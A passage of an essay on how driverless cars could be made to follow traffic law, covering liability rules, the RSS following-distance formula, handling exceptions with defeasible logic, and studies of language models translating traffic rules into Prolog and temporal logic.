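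Dutch liability law adds further duties. A car's owner must compensate an injured pedestrian or cyclist unless the driver was in no way to blame for the crash (force majeure). Courts seldom accept this defence. They expect drivers to allow for cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road, and when the victim is under 14 the defence works only if the child was reckless almost to the point of intent. The Munich planner does nearly the opposite, because it gives less weight to people who step into the road.

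In practice, a car should do whatever is reasonable to avoid hitting people, and the courts have said only a little about what is unreasonable. In one Dutch Supreme Court case, a driver swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and hit another car. The court held that he could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself rather than swerve.

### Building in, reasoning about or learning the law

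Engineers could try to make a car comply with such a code in three ways. They could design it so that it cannot break the rules, and verify the design before release. They could give it a model of the law and have it reason about each manoeuvre as it drives. Or they could train it until it behaves lawfully without explicit legal reasoning.

Designing a machine so that it cannot break its rules works well when its setting is predictable, as with a lift. Engineers cannot predict everything a car will meet on a public road, so a check before release covers only part of it.

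A car that reasons about the law can handle the structure of the traffic code, including its exceptions and priorities, but it cannot determine by logic alone whether stopping at a yellow light is reasonable. Lawyers answer such questions by comparing past cases, and researchers have written programs that do something similar. Most of those programs produce arguments for two opposing sides, whereas a car needs one reliable answer immediately. Dutch court decisions on traffic liability are also too few and too inconsistent to provide such an answer.

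Training a neural network seems more promising for vague terms, since the network can learn what drivers usually treat as reasonable. But training doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour, and the test scenarios rely on someone's unwritten and possibly incomplete interpretation of the law. Engineers would still want a formal version of the traffic code to check the tests against and to identify what needs retesting when the law changes. A trained network's decisions are hard to explain, but this matters less than it would in court because the car's main task is to drive lawfully rather than to give reasons for its decisions.

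Engineers don't need to define a vague term completely if they can keep the car's behaviour well within what the rule allows. Dutch drivers may not use full-beam headlights when following another vehicle "at a short distance". If a car dipped its lights at 300 metres, its engineers would not need to decide exactly where a short distance ends. This works because dipping the lights early has very little downside. Following distance is harder to set this way because a gap that is too small is dangerous, while one that is too large encourages other drivers to cut in and wastes road space.

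### Reasonable care as a formula

The best-known policy for following distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that Intel bought in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present the rules as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted an interpretation that agrees with how people understand the law, doesn't make cars so timid that they block traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car follows it.

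They guarantee only that a car following the rules will never be to blame for a crash and will be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, since others can hit even a faultless car. They argue that statistics could not establish this in practice. Human driving involves about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think the public will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Testing for that would take about 30 billion miles, or 150 times what Waymo's cars have driven, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

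For a car following another vehicle, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the vehicle in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the strongest acceleration of the car behind during that time. B is the hardest that the vehicle in front might brake, and b is the least that the car behind will brake in response. The formula imagines the worst combination of these. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still speeding up, and the car behind then brakes no harder than it has to.

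Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. While it responds, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared (b), it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 40 metres. If b is 6 instead of 4, the required gap falls to 22 metres.

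| Least braking by the car behind (b) | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | About 1,600 |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 | About 2,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 0.6 | About 4,200 |

The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap. The top row matches the familiar two-second rule, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The value of b is how hard the car is committed to braking in an emergency, which can be well below what the brakes can deliver. A higher value lets more cars use the road, but it means harsher stops for passengers and less time for whoever is behind to react. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, notes that the required responses can be quite harsh on comfort and fuel use.

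### Judgement in the parameters

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula misses some collisions that happen while both vehicles are still braking, the case that the Isabelle safe-distance checker had to cover. They added a correction. Intel supported the project, which included an Intel engineer.

The physical inputs are harder to correct. A car cannot detect whether the vehicle ahead has upgraded brakes or unusually good tyres, and its own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. The two vehicles may also be on different surfaces, as when one follows a cleared track through snow and the other drifts onto ice beside it. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two vehicles at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) under various braking assumptions, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity. If the car can rely on at least 0.6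 g and the vehicle ahead can't exceed 1 g, the gap is about 40 metres. If ice might cut the car's own braking to 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. It reaches 727 metres, their largest figure, if the vehicle in front stops instantly.

A car that always assumed the worst would be useless on a dry summer road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on this ground. To guarantee that it would never hit the vehicle in front, a car would have to assume that every vehicle could brake like a race car. Human drivers also make assumptions about each other, and the RSS parameters let each society choose its own balance between safety and usefulness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say that the parameter values need discussion with regulators.

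This is a good reply to anyone who wants a guarantee without assumptions. But the formula still leaves the meaning of "reasonable care" to its parameters, which also determine who is at fault. Suppose the car in the top row keeps its 40.4 metres, and the vehicle in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the car behind brakes only at the required minimum of 4 m/s², it hits the stationary vehicle at about 23 km/h. Under RSS the car behind is not at fault, because the vehicle in front exceeded the assumed limit. A court might think that a careful driver would have allowed for better brakes.

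Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) later generalised the formula so that engineers can replace the assumed hard stop with another braking profile (a pattern of speed over time). This allows gentler responses, but regulators then have to approve whole profiles as well as a handful of numbers.

Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the conditions in which a car operates into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, each with its own parameters and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. They apply the same idea to driving past parked cars. If a car assumed that each one hid a child about to run out, traffic would never move. It could instead assume a low risk in the middle of the night, a higher one when children are nearby and a very high one when a ball rolls into the road. This is much closer to how people use the word "reasonable",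 but someone still has to list the cues and might leave out a kite or a loose dog.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speed limits seem to avoid these problems, since a car is either above the limit or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented in 2013 and later published as a chapter of *Robot Law*. They gave 52 programmers the same data and asked each to write software that would issue speeding tickets. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, and the limits came from a separate file.

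Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, each working alone with two weeks to write a program. Some had instructions to implement the letter of the law, while others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit, all for the same drive.

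Most of the disagreement was about things the law never had to specify. If a sensor takes a reading every second and the car is slightly too fast for 90 seconds, a literal program could issue 90 tickets. A program that treats consecutive readings as a single offence would issue one ticket, and a program that allows a margin of 5 mph might issue none. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and uses discretion, so the legislature had no reason to say how long an offence lasts. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued far more tickets than an officer would. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one of the programmers said they would not drive on roads policed by their own code, and the exception wanted a back door for herself.

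The experiment concerned enforcement, which is only partly relevant to a driverless car. Whether 90 seconds of speeding counts as one offence or 90 doesn't matter for a car that never speeds, but engineers face the same question when they decide how to score violations in a rulebook.

During the commute, hills pushed the car above the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it. A driverless car would have to aim a little below the limit or tolerate small excesses, and the posted limit doesn't specify which. Human drivers benefit from a tolerance that isn't written into the law. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote many laws implicitly assuming lenient enforcement. Red-light cameras, for example, often have a deliberate grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

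The students had no legal training and were completing an assignment, so results would probably vary less among professional teams with lawyers. But few rules are simpler than the one the students were given. According to Robohub, the researchers concluded that people with rule-making authority should make decisions like these, and that the code should be open to inspection.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

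Even precise rules can conflict, and Dutch law settles many of these conflicts in advance. Traffic signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and traffic lights override signs about priority. When two speed limits apply, the lower one counts. Instructions from a police officer override all of these.

Lawyers also use general principles to resolve conflicts between rules. A higher law takes precedence over a lower one, which is how Article 5 overrides the regulations, and a specific rule takes precedence over a general one. For instance, Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but a driver coming from an unpaved road must give way to drivers on a paved one.

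Ordinary logic handles this badly. If one rule says that the car must give way and another says that it need not, the two contradict each other, and in classical logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. Defeasible logic avoids this by treating each rule as one that normally holds but can lose to a stronger rule. For a car on a paved road and another vehicle x:

```
r1: from_right(x)               ⇒  give_way(x)
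r2: from_right(x), unpaved(x)   ⇒  ¬give_way(x)
r2 > r1
```

Here the double arrow means "normally implies", and the last line ranks r2 above r1. If the only known fact is that a van is approaching from the right, r1 applies and the car must give way. If the van is also known to be on an unpaved road, r2 applies and overrides r1, so the car no longer has to give way. In classical logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. Without the last line, the two rules would block each other, and it would be impossible to conclude either that the car must give way or that it need not. Defeasible logic ranks rules to work out which duties apply, whereas a rulebook ranks them to compare trajectories that violate them.

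Programmers can also write the exceptions into the rule itself, so that r1 becomes "give way to traffic from the right unless it is on an unpaved road". The ranked version follows the structure of the statute, which makes it easier for lawyers to check and for engineers to update. The version with built-in exceptions makes it easier to trace the car's behaviour to a single rule. A program can translate the ranked version into this one, so engineers could keep both.

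### Whether the list can be completed

Neither version helps with an exception that nobody has entered. Dutch law had general rules on priority and a separate rule that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out of an entrance, must give way to everyone. No statutory principle determined which prevailed until the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 in favour of the rule on special manoeuvres. Before then, a programmer who needed to rank them would have had to guess the court's decision.

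The software also cannot detect from the list itself whether an exception is missing. The car normally applies a rule unless it can establish an exception, so omitting an exception has the same effect as deciding that none exists. Sometimes this only causes a delay, as when the car waits behind a fallen tree because no exception allows it to cross a line to get round. The omission is much more serious if the car has priority and the missing exception would have made it give way to someone who has collapsed in the road.

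Lawmakers use catch-all clauses to avoid having to list every exception. Dutch law allows a driver to break a traffic rule when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by driving carefully through a red light with a badly injured passenger. The clause covers cases that nobody has imagined, but only because "necessary" and "legitimate interest" are open-textured, meaning that their application to new cases is not settled in advance. Software that could judge those cases correctly would have little need for a list of exceptions.

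A long list of exceptions is still useful because most driving is ordinary and the same few exceptions recur. Engineers can keep extending the list as courts decide cases and cars encounter new situations. But they can't prove that it is complete, so they also need to choose what the car does when nothing on the list seems to fit. They usually have it slow down, which is often a good choice.

### When caution breaks the law

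Driving slowly can be unlawful too. In 2015, police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for holding up traffic at 24 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. California law forbids driving so slowly that it blocks the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation, due to a hill or required by law. Article 5 would have covered the same behaviour in the Netherlands.

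Google's policy kept its cars well under the speed limit but risked breaking the rule against obstructing traffic. A speed limit sets only a maximum, and the obstruction rule contains no number. The phrase "necessary for safe operation" is also harder for a machine to interpret than for a person. Google might have argued that the low speed was necessary for its car because the software was not yet safe at 35 mph, but that would not settle whether other drivers should have to put up with it.

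Unexpected caution can be dangerous. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions had probably contributed.

### Speeding and mounting the pavement

The Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or drive onto the pavement, and received 178 responses to its consultation. Reed and colleagues, one of whom worked at Jaguar Land Rover, analysed the published answers and found that people disagreed on when a car may break a rule.

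Some respondents wanted no exceptions to speed limits. They said that the usual tolerance exists because speedometers used to be inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a machine that measures its speed continuously. They also said that any tolerance would become the real limit. Others would allow a small excess for perhaps 5 or 10 seconds, to finish overtaking or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. Some wanted cars to keep up with surrounding traffic. Nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit, or to speed because a passenger asked.

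Overtaking is the best case for an exception to the speed limit. Suppose a car at the limit of 25 metres per second is passing a lorry travelling at 20, and still has 30 metres to gain when an oncoming car appears, also travelling at 25. At the limit, the overtaking car needs 6 seconds, during which the two cars close by 300 metres. At 28 metres per second, it needs under 4 seconds, and they close by about 200. If the oncoming car is 250 metres away, speeding up lets the overtaking car return to its lane safely, while staying at the limit risks a head-on crash unless it can brake and drop back behind the lorry.

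Opponents replied that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that needs excessive speed, or should abandon it. They are right about beginning one, but a planner can treat the limit as fixed when it decides whether to overtake and still be allowed to exceed it briefly if something unforeseen happens halfway. Engineers would have to keep this exception out of the decision to overtake, because the planner would otherwise begin manoeuvres that rely on it.

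British law gives a driver who goes onto a footpath a defence if the purpose was to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, though the courts have said very little about what counts. A majority of respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although the Highway Code advises drivers against this. Only about a third would let a car mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing. A car that drove up close to someone at a café table could frighten them, even at walking pace and with no risk of a collision.

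Reed and colleagues conclude that neither more traffic rules nor more training data would settle such cases. They propose an "ethical goal function", which legislators would define with help from the public and the car would use to compare obeying a rule with breaking it. They want the function to cover the final outcome as well as who acts, what they do, how others perceive it and how events unfold over time. Legislators could revise it as values changed, and regions could have different versions. Reed and colleagues reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose whom to protect, because a selfish choice might lead to a pedestrian's death.

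Asking legislators to define the goal function fits the case for public rankings of safety rules. But a goal function is a cost function chosen democratically, so legislators would still have to assign numbers to harm and delay. They often choose words like "reasonable" because they can agree on the word without agreeing on how it applies to particular cases. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet supplied such a function.

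### Customs that the law does not recognise

Many people drive slowly through stop signs without fully stopping, and Tesla's driver-assistance software once allowed this as an exception to the rule. It let cars roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In 2022, after talks with the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

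One argument for the feature is Gerdes and Thornton's earlier point that people roll through stop signs, and a car that stops completely may surprise the driver behind. But the rule to stop is not vague, so rolling through can't be defended as an interpretation of it. The feature also depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and part of the reason for making drivers stop is to give them time to notice someone they have missed. Tesla also had only convenience, not an emergency, to justify breaking the rule.

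The recall fits the stricter position of Gerdes and his later co-authors that a car may break a clear rule only to avoid a collision. The Google case is different because obeying the speed limit never required the car to drive at 24 mph. Custom seems a legitimate guide to words such as "normal and reasonable movement", whose meaning depends partly on what other drivers do, but it is a much weaker reason for ignoring a clear rule.

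### The careful and competent driver

British law uses an imagined driver to judge driving that no precise rule covers. The Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. A court can apply this test to a situation that nobody foresaw, because it can consider what a competent and careful driver would have done without needing a list of exceptions.

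The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same standard to self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Dutch liability law is stricter still, because only a perfect driver can fully escape liability after a collision between two motor vehicles.

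Under the Act, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so perfect obedience to traffic law isn't required. A car that briefly exceeds the speed limit on a hill could still meet the test, but "acceptably" is another vague word that someone will have to turn into a number.

An engineer can't program a car to act as a careful and competent driver would, but can use that standard to test the car's behaviour and argue about parameters. The comparison is harder when the car reacts faster than a human. Suppose a careful driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react follows at 40 metres when travelling at 20 metres per second. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds covers 20 metres less before it brakes, so it could follow at 20 metres with the same margin. The 2024 Act is worded in terms of a level of safety, which seems to permit the smaller gap,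 but the older test concerns the way someone drives, and a careful human driver would not follow that closely.

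## Translating rules without human intervention

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand would be slow, but large language models can read a statute and write code, so they could do much of the work. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2025) argue that driverless cars need an executable version of traffic law alongside machine learning. It is less clear whether a language model can produce a version that people could use without completing or correcting it.

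### Three jobs in one translation

Under a rule from German case law, a driver on a road with a solid white line may overtake if he does not touch the line and keeps a sufficient distance from other road users. Turning this rule into code involves three jobs. The first is parsing the sentence as a permission that requires both conditions to hold. The second is adding unstated information, such as the fact that the line separates two directions of traffic. The third is specifying what the rule leaves open, in this case how many metres count as sufficient.

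The jobs differ in what makes an answer correct. Grammar usually determines the parse, and anyone can check background facts against real roads. But a legislature, regulator or court has to set what counts as a sufficient distance, because neither English nor facts about roads determine it.

Parsing a legal rule sometimes requires a legal decision. In a paper in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging discuss an artificial provision based on Polish criminal law. It punishes anyone who drives under the influence of "alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat". The grammar allows the threat condition to apply either to both alcohol and the other substances or only to the other substances. A drunk driver on an empty road is innocent under the first reading and guilty under the second.

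In all ten runs, ChatGPT chose the reading that always requires a threat, and further prompting did not produce the other reading. Someone who saw the same answer ten times might reasonably conclude that the provision was clear.

### Twenty rules about a white line

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. They took 20 rules about the solid white line from German court decisions, translated them into English, and gave them to the model with a list of 60 predicates. They compared three methods.

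| Method | Form of the rule | Worked examples | Correct out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-stage prompt | Ordinary English | None | 15 |
| Direct translation | Ordinary English | 19 | 12 |
| Translation from Logical English | Restricted English meant to avoid ambiguity | 19 | 11 |

In the four-stage prompt, the model first identifies who is doing what, under what conditions, and whether the rule forbids, requires or permits it. It then describes the traffic scene in plain words, including the rule's unstated assumptions. Next it writes the Prolog code, and finally it presents all of this in a standard format with a short explanation.

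One of the 20 rules forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane for overtaking. With the variable names shortened, the model's translation was:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
    driving_on(D, L1),
    driving_on(V, L1),
    adjacent(L1, L2),
    oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    separated_by_line(L1, Line, L2),
    solid_white(Line),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
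```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". Driver D may not overtake vehicle V if both are in lane L1, the next lane (L2) carries oncoming traffic, a solid white line separates the lanes, and D would use L2 to overtake. Because of the last condition, D may still pass a bicycle without leaving L1.

The rule does not specify that the lanes are adjacent or that the line runs between them, so the model had to supply both facts. It also listed as background that roads with a solid white line have at least one lane in each direction. This is not always true, and other rules in the same test concern lines that mark the edge of the road. The mistake did no harm here because the clause includes its conditions explicitly, but it shows how a model can generalise too far from one rule.

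The advantage of the four-stage prompt is also uncertain. It correctly translated four rules that direct translation got wrong, but failed on one that direct translation got right. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

### What went wrong

Some failures were parsing errors. When a rule mentioned a lane for going straight ahead or turning left, direct translation produced "and" instead of "or". The four-stage prompt avoided this error.

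All three methods failed on a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. None of the translations linked the ban to the width of the lane. A clause banning all overtaking in narrow lanes would be wrong, because "too narrow" depends on the vehicles. A four-metre lane may have room for a motorcycle to pass a bicycle but not for a car to pass a lorry.

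Another problem was that Prolog has no built-in operators for time. The model tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into static prohibitions. A car that rechecked the prohibition many times a second would still wait at the light, but it would have more trouble with rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as the grace period after another vehicle cuts in. Zin and colleagues suggest adding time operators or a formal way to reason about events.

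For vague terms, the model often wrote predicates such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without defining a safe distance. These predicates are faithful to the law, but a car cannot evaluate them.

A correct translation can still be unusable. One of the 20 rules allows a driver to cross the line only in exceptional cases, and the graders marked two of its three translations correct. The rule does not list the exceptional cases, so a faithful translation cannot list them either.

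Rules that are correct individually can also conflict. One rule forbids cargo from sticking out over the centre line. Another allows properly stowed cargo to do so if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. The four-stage prompt translated both correctly. But unless the second rule is ranked above the first, as in defeasible logic, the same load could be both prohibited and permitted. Zin and colleagues found that the model captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently rank conflicting rules.

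### The human work behind the result

Zin and colleagues describe the four-stage method as working "without human intervention", meaning that nobody has to rewrite a rule or add context before the model translates it. This saves work compared with the Logical English method, which needs a rewritten rule and still did worst in this test.

People did much of the other work, however. The 60 predicates came from earlier Prolog translations written by hand, so the model started with a vocabulary suited to the task. It could add its own predicates, but the researchers leave checking them to future work.

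German judges had also settled many of the difficult questions that cannot be answered from the road sign alone. They had decided, for instance, that a driver may not cross the line to pass a car waiting to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. The test therefore mostly measured parsing and background knowledge, with a few vague terms left to interpret.

Finally, human experts had to grade the translations to identify the five that were wrong. At the same error rate, a code of 200 rules would contain about 50 faulty translations that someone would have to find.

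The sample is small, all the rules concern one road marking, and the model is old. The paper first appeared at a workshop in December 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The human contributions affect the conclusion more than these limitations do, because a higher score on the same test would not show that a model could translate the rules without human help.

TR2MTL, an earlier system from 2024, prompts a model to translate traffic rules step by step into metric temporal logic, and its developers intended people to remain involved. In a 2025 talk, *Translating German traffic cases into logical rules*, Satoh described earlier work by Zin's group. GPT-4o extracted rules from German judgments, and language models then put them into Logical English and Prolog. The talk's summary reports high accuracy but gives no figures. Extracting rules from judgments matters for vague law because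 a model can collect answers that courts have already given.

### Matching laws to traffic scenes

A car also has to work out which rules apply where it is. The April 2026 study *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* addresses this with a catalogue of 227 tags for features such as T-junctions, road markings and weather. The researchers divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each by hand with the tags that define when it applies. To get a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to do the same labelling, they left the model unchanged and trained a short string of extra input for each tag, which works like a learned hint.

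Without training, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. For example, it often tagged provisions mentioning traffic lights as applying only at junctions or crossings. With the learned hints, it found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it assigned were correct.

The system retrieves a provision only when the scene has all of the provision's tags, so if the model adds a tag for background that the law does not contain, the system may miss the provision where it applies. For example, if the model wrongly adds "junction" to a rule about traffic lights, the car will not retrieve that rule at the lights before a one-lane bridge.

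The researchers tested the whole system on 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. For each combination, the model retrieved the relevant provisions and listed what the car must and must not do. The researchers compared these lists with answers they had derived by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared words, the system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions. The best alternative methods scored 0.36 and 0.39.

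This is a large improvement, but shared words are a weak test of legal accuracy. "Must yield to vehicles from the left" and "must yield to vehicles from the right" share six of their seven words and would score 0.86, although a car that confused them would be dangerous. The system scored 0.59 and 0.68 on another measure, which accounts for word order.

The system produces written requirements rather than executable logic, so something else still has to turn an instruction to slow down into a speed. People labelled the provisions, wrote the model answers and checked the results when the researchers used the system to monitor 20 automated vehicles. The method could save a lot of work once set up, but it depends on human legal judgement for all three tasks.

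### Tests with newer models

In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used newer models on longer legal texts. They translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words each, into linear temporal logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the vocabulary of 352 propositions, a task that people had done in the white-line test. People still wrote six example formulas by hand.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two drafts of every formula. Software then finds sequences of events that some drafts allow and others forbid, and Kimi judges whether each sequence fits the law. The models revise their drafts using these judgements, and the process repeats until the drafts are stable and close enough in meaning.

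All four first drafts had the same meaning for only 25% of the Virginia sections, compared with 87% of a set of short instructions for robots. The process eventually settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections, but one of these formulas forbade nothing. For each of the other 106, the researchers generated a short sequence of events that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law, which it did in 89 cases (84%).

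That is encouraging for statutes of this length, but the check can only catch formulas that are too strict. A formula that is too lenient can pass, because everything it forbids may still be illegal. One Virginia section requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". The formula translates this as "eventually", which on its own would allow a driver to pull over ten minutes later. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct translation.

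The revision process may also hide useful disagreement. Two drafts can differ because one contains a mistake or because the law has two defensible readings. In either case, Kimi selects one version, and the final formula doesn't show that there was an alternative.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, examine disagreements between language models' formalisations of law. They asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to formalise ten provisions of European Union law, none of them about traffic. Software then compared the results in pairs, searching for cases where the two gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case.

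Some disagreements came from errors. Kimi K2.5, for example, treated a rule about the burden of proof as an extra condition for a contract term to be unfair. Other disagreements reflected real disputes about the law. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a police system that uses biometric data to sort people by race. Four applied an exception to any law enforcement use, while the other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same exception.

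The models received only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and court decisions a lawyer would consult. More context would probably have prevented some of the errors. It would not have settled the question about the AI Act, because commentators disagree about it too.

Unstated conditions remain a problem in newer work on traffic law. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a language model to turn traffic laws into scenarios for testing cars. Six people with experience in the field generally rated its translations well. The paper attributes weaker results mainly to laws that do not state the exact conditions or what the road users are doing.

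### Whether stronger models remove the need for human judgement

None of these tests used the strongest models available by late 2026, so they probably understate what machines can now do. There is a strong case that better models will close the gap in parsing. But on one set of artificial instructions, the accuracy of Saha and colleagues' system rose from 76% to 100% when they removed the sentences whose timing had two plausible readings. All the system's errors on that set therefore came from choosing between readings, which better parsing cannot fix.

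The argument is also strong for background knowledge. Facts about lanes, lights and overtaking are widely available, and testers can find a model's mistakes by trying it on more scenes. Training on only a few hundred provisions greatly improved a small model's tagging.

When courts have not decided a question, such as what following distance the law requires, a stronger model could read every relevant judgment, predict what a court would say and propose a distance with good reasons. Its proposal might be better than an engineer's. But a court could still reject it, because being good at predicting a legal standard does not give a model the authority to set one.

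Defenders of automation can reply that people do not settle these questions in advance either. Courts decide them one dispute at a time, and where the law gives no number, engineers choose one that no legislature has approved. A model could learn from both the court decisions and the engineers' numbers. Manas and colleagues report that Yu's team used hundreds of recorded lane changes to estimate how far a vehicle has to move sideways before it interferes with others, and that Maierhofer's team worked with legal experts to match its rules to court decisions.

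The reply is right that engineers have no special authority. It would be inconsistent to accept the researchers' reaction time of 0.3 seconds for the German safe-distance rule but reject the same number merely because a model generated it. In both cases, the number is provisional until a regulator or court considers it.

But past judgments concern human drivers, so a model can learn little from them about how closely a car with faster reactions may follow. A model that learned its threshold from the German motorway recordings might classify tailgating as normal.

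A court also hears both sides, gives reasons and allows appeals, whereas a threshold in software can reach a whole fleet before anyone affected has objected. A regulator could provide similar safeguards by publishing a model's proposed thresholds and inviting objections before adopting or changing the thresholds. A legislature could even delegate some of these decisions to a model. The model's authority would then come from the statute, and people would still decide how much authority to delegate and when to withdraw it.

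Under such an arrangement, people would spend less time writing formulas and more time answering questions that models had identified. Vernie and Grabmair, for example, grouped similar disagreements and had a model turn 148 of them into short factual scenarios that a lawyer could assess, about 15 for each provision. At that rate, 200 traffic rules would produce about 3,000 scenarios, although the number would probably be lower because they deliberately chose complex provisions.

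Lawyers would also need to check some cases on which the models agree. In the example about unfair contract terms, GLM-5.1 avoided Kimi's error about proof, but both models treated one way of showing that a term was not individually negotiated as the only way. Comparing their answers could not reveal this shared mistake.

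## Recognising on the road what a rule mentions

Even if lawyers and language models could translate every traffic rule into a perfect formula, a car would still have to work out which of the formula's predicates were true of the street ahead. A car cannot follow the rule "If the light is red, do not enter the junction" unless it can tell whether the light is red. Sensors supply only colours, distances and speeds, which the perception and prediction software has to turn into yes-or-no statements.

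Some predicates are much harder to evaluate than others. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, the legal AI researcher Prakken lists terms in Dutch law that people understand at once but a machine has to recognise or judge. They refer to objects such as tunnels and roundabouts, spatial relations such as "blocking" a crossing, and people, such as someone who "moves with difficulty".

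### From a speed limit to an officer's wave

To evaluate "the car is above the speed limit", the software needs the car's speed and the limit. The car measures its own speed with only a small error, which it can allow for by aiming for 48 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The limit can be harder to establish, because the map may be older than the roadworks and a van may hide the sign. If the car misses a temporary 30 km/h sign and continues at 50, it is 20 km/h too fast, which is too large an error for any sensible margin to cover.

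Article 49 of the Dutch regulations requires drivers to give way to people who move with difficulty. To follow this rule, the car has to detect a person, track her long enough to see how she moves, and infer whether a slow or uneven walk is a sign of difficulty. A wheelchair or walking frame is a useful clue, but someone with a bad hip may have neither, and someone else may be walking slowly because he is reading his phone. If a person is standing at the kerb, the car can't judge how she walks until she steps out.

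Engineers could avoid the problem by making the car give way to everyone who seems about to cross. It would then comply with Article 49 without assessing anyone's health, but it would also stop for many people who have no priority. If engineers did build software to recognise disability, they would have to restrict how the car used that information. Germany's ethics commission forbids a car to use people's physical constitution to choose between victims in an unavoidable accident. The two rules cover different situations, so a car could follow both, but only if its planner used information about disability at crossings and excluded it from decisions in a crash.

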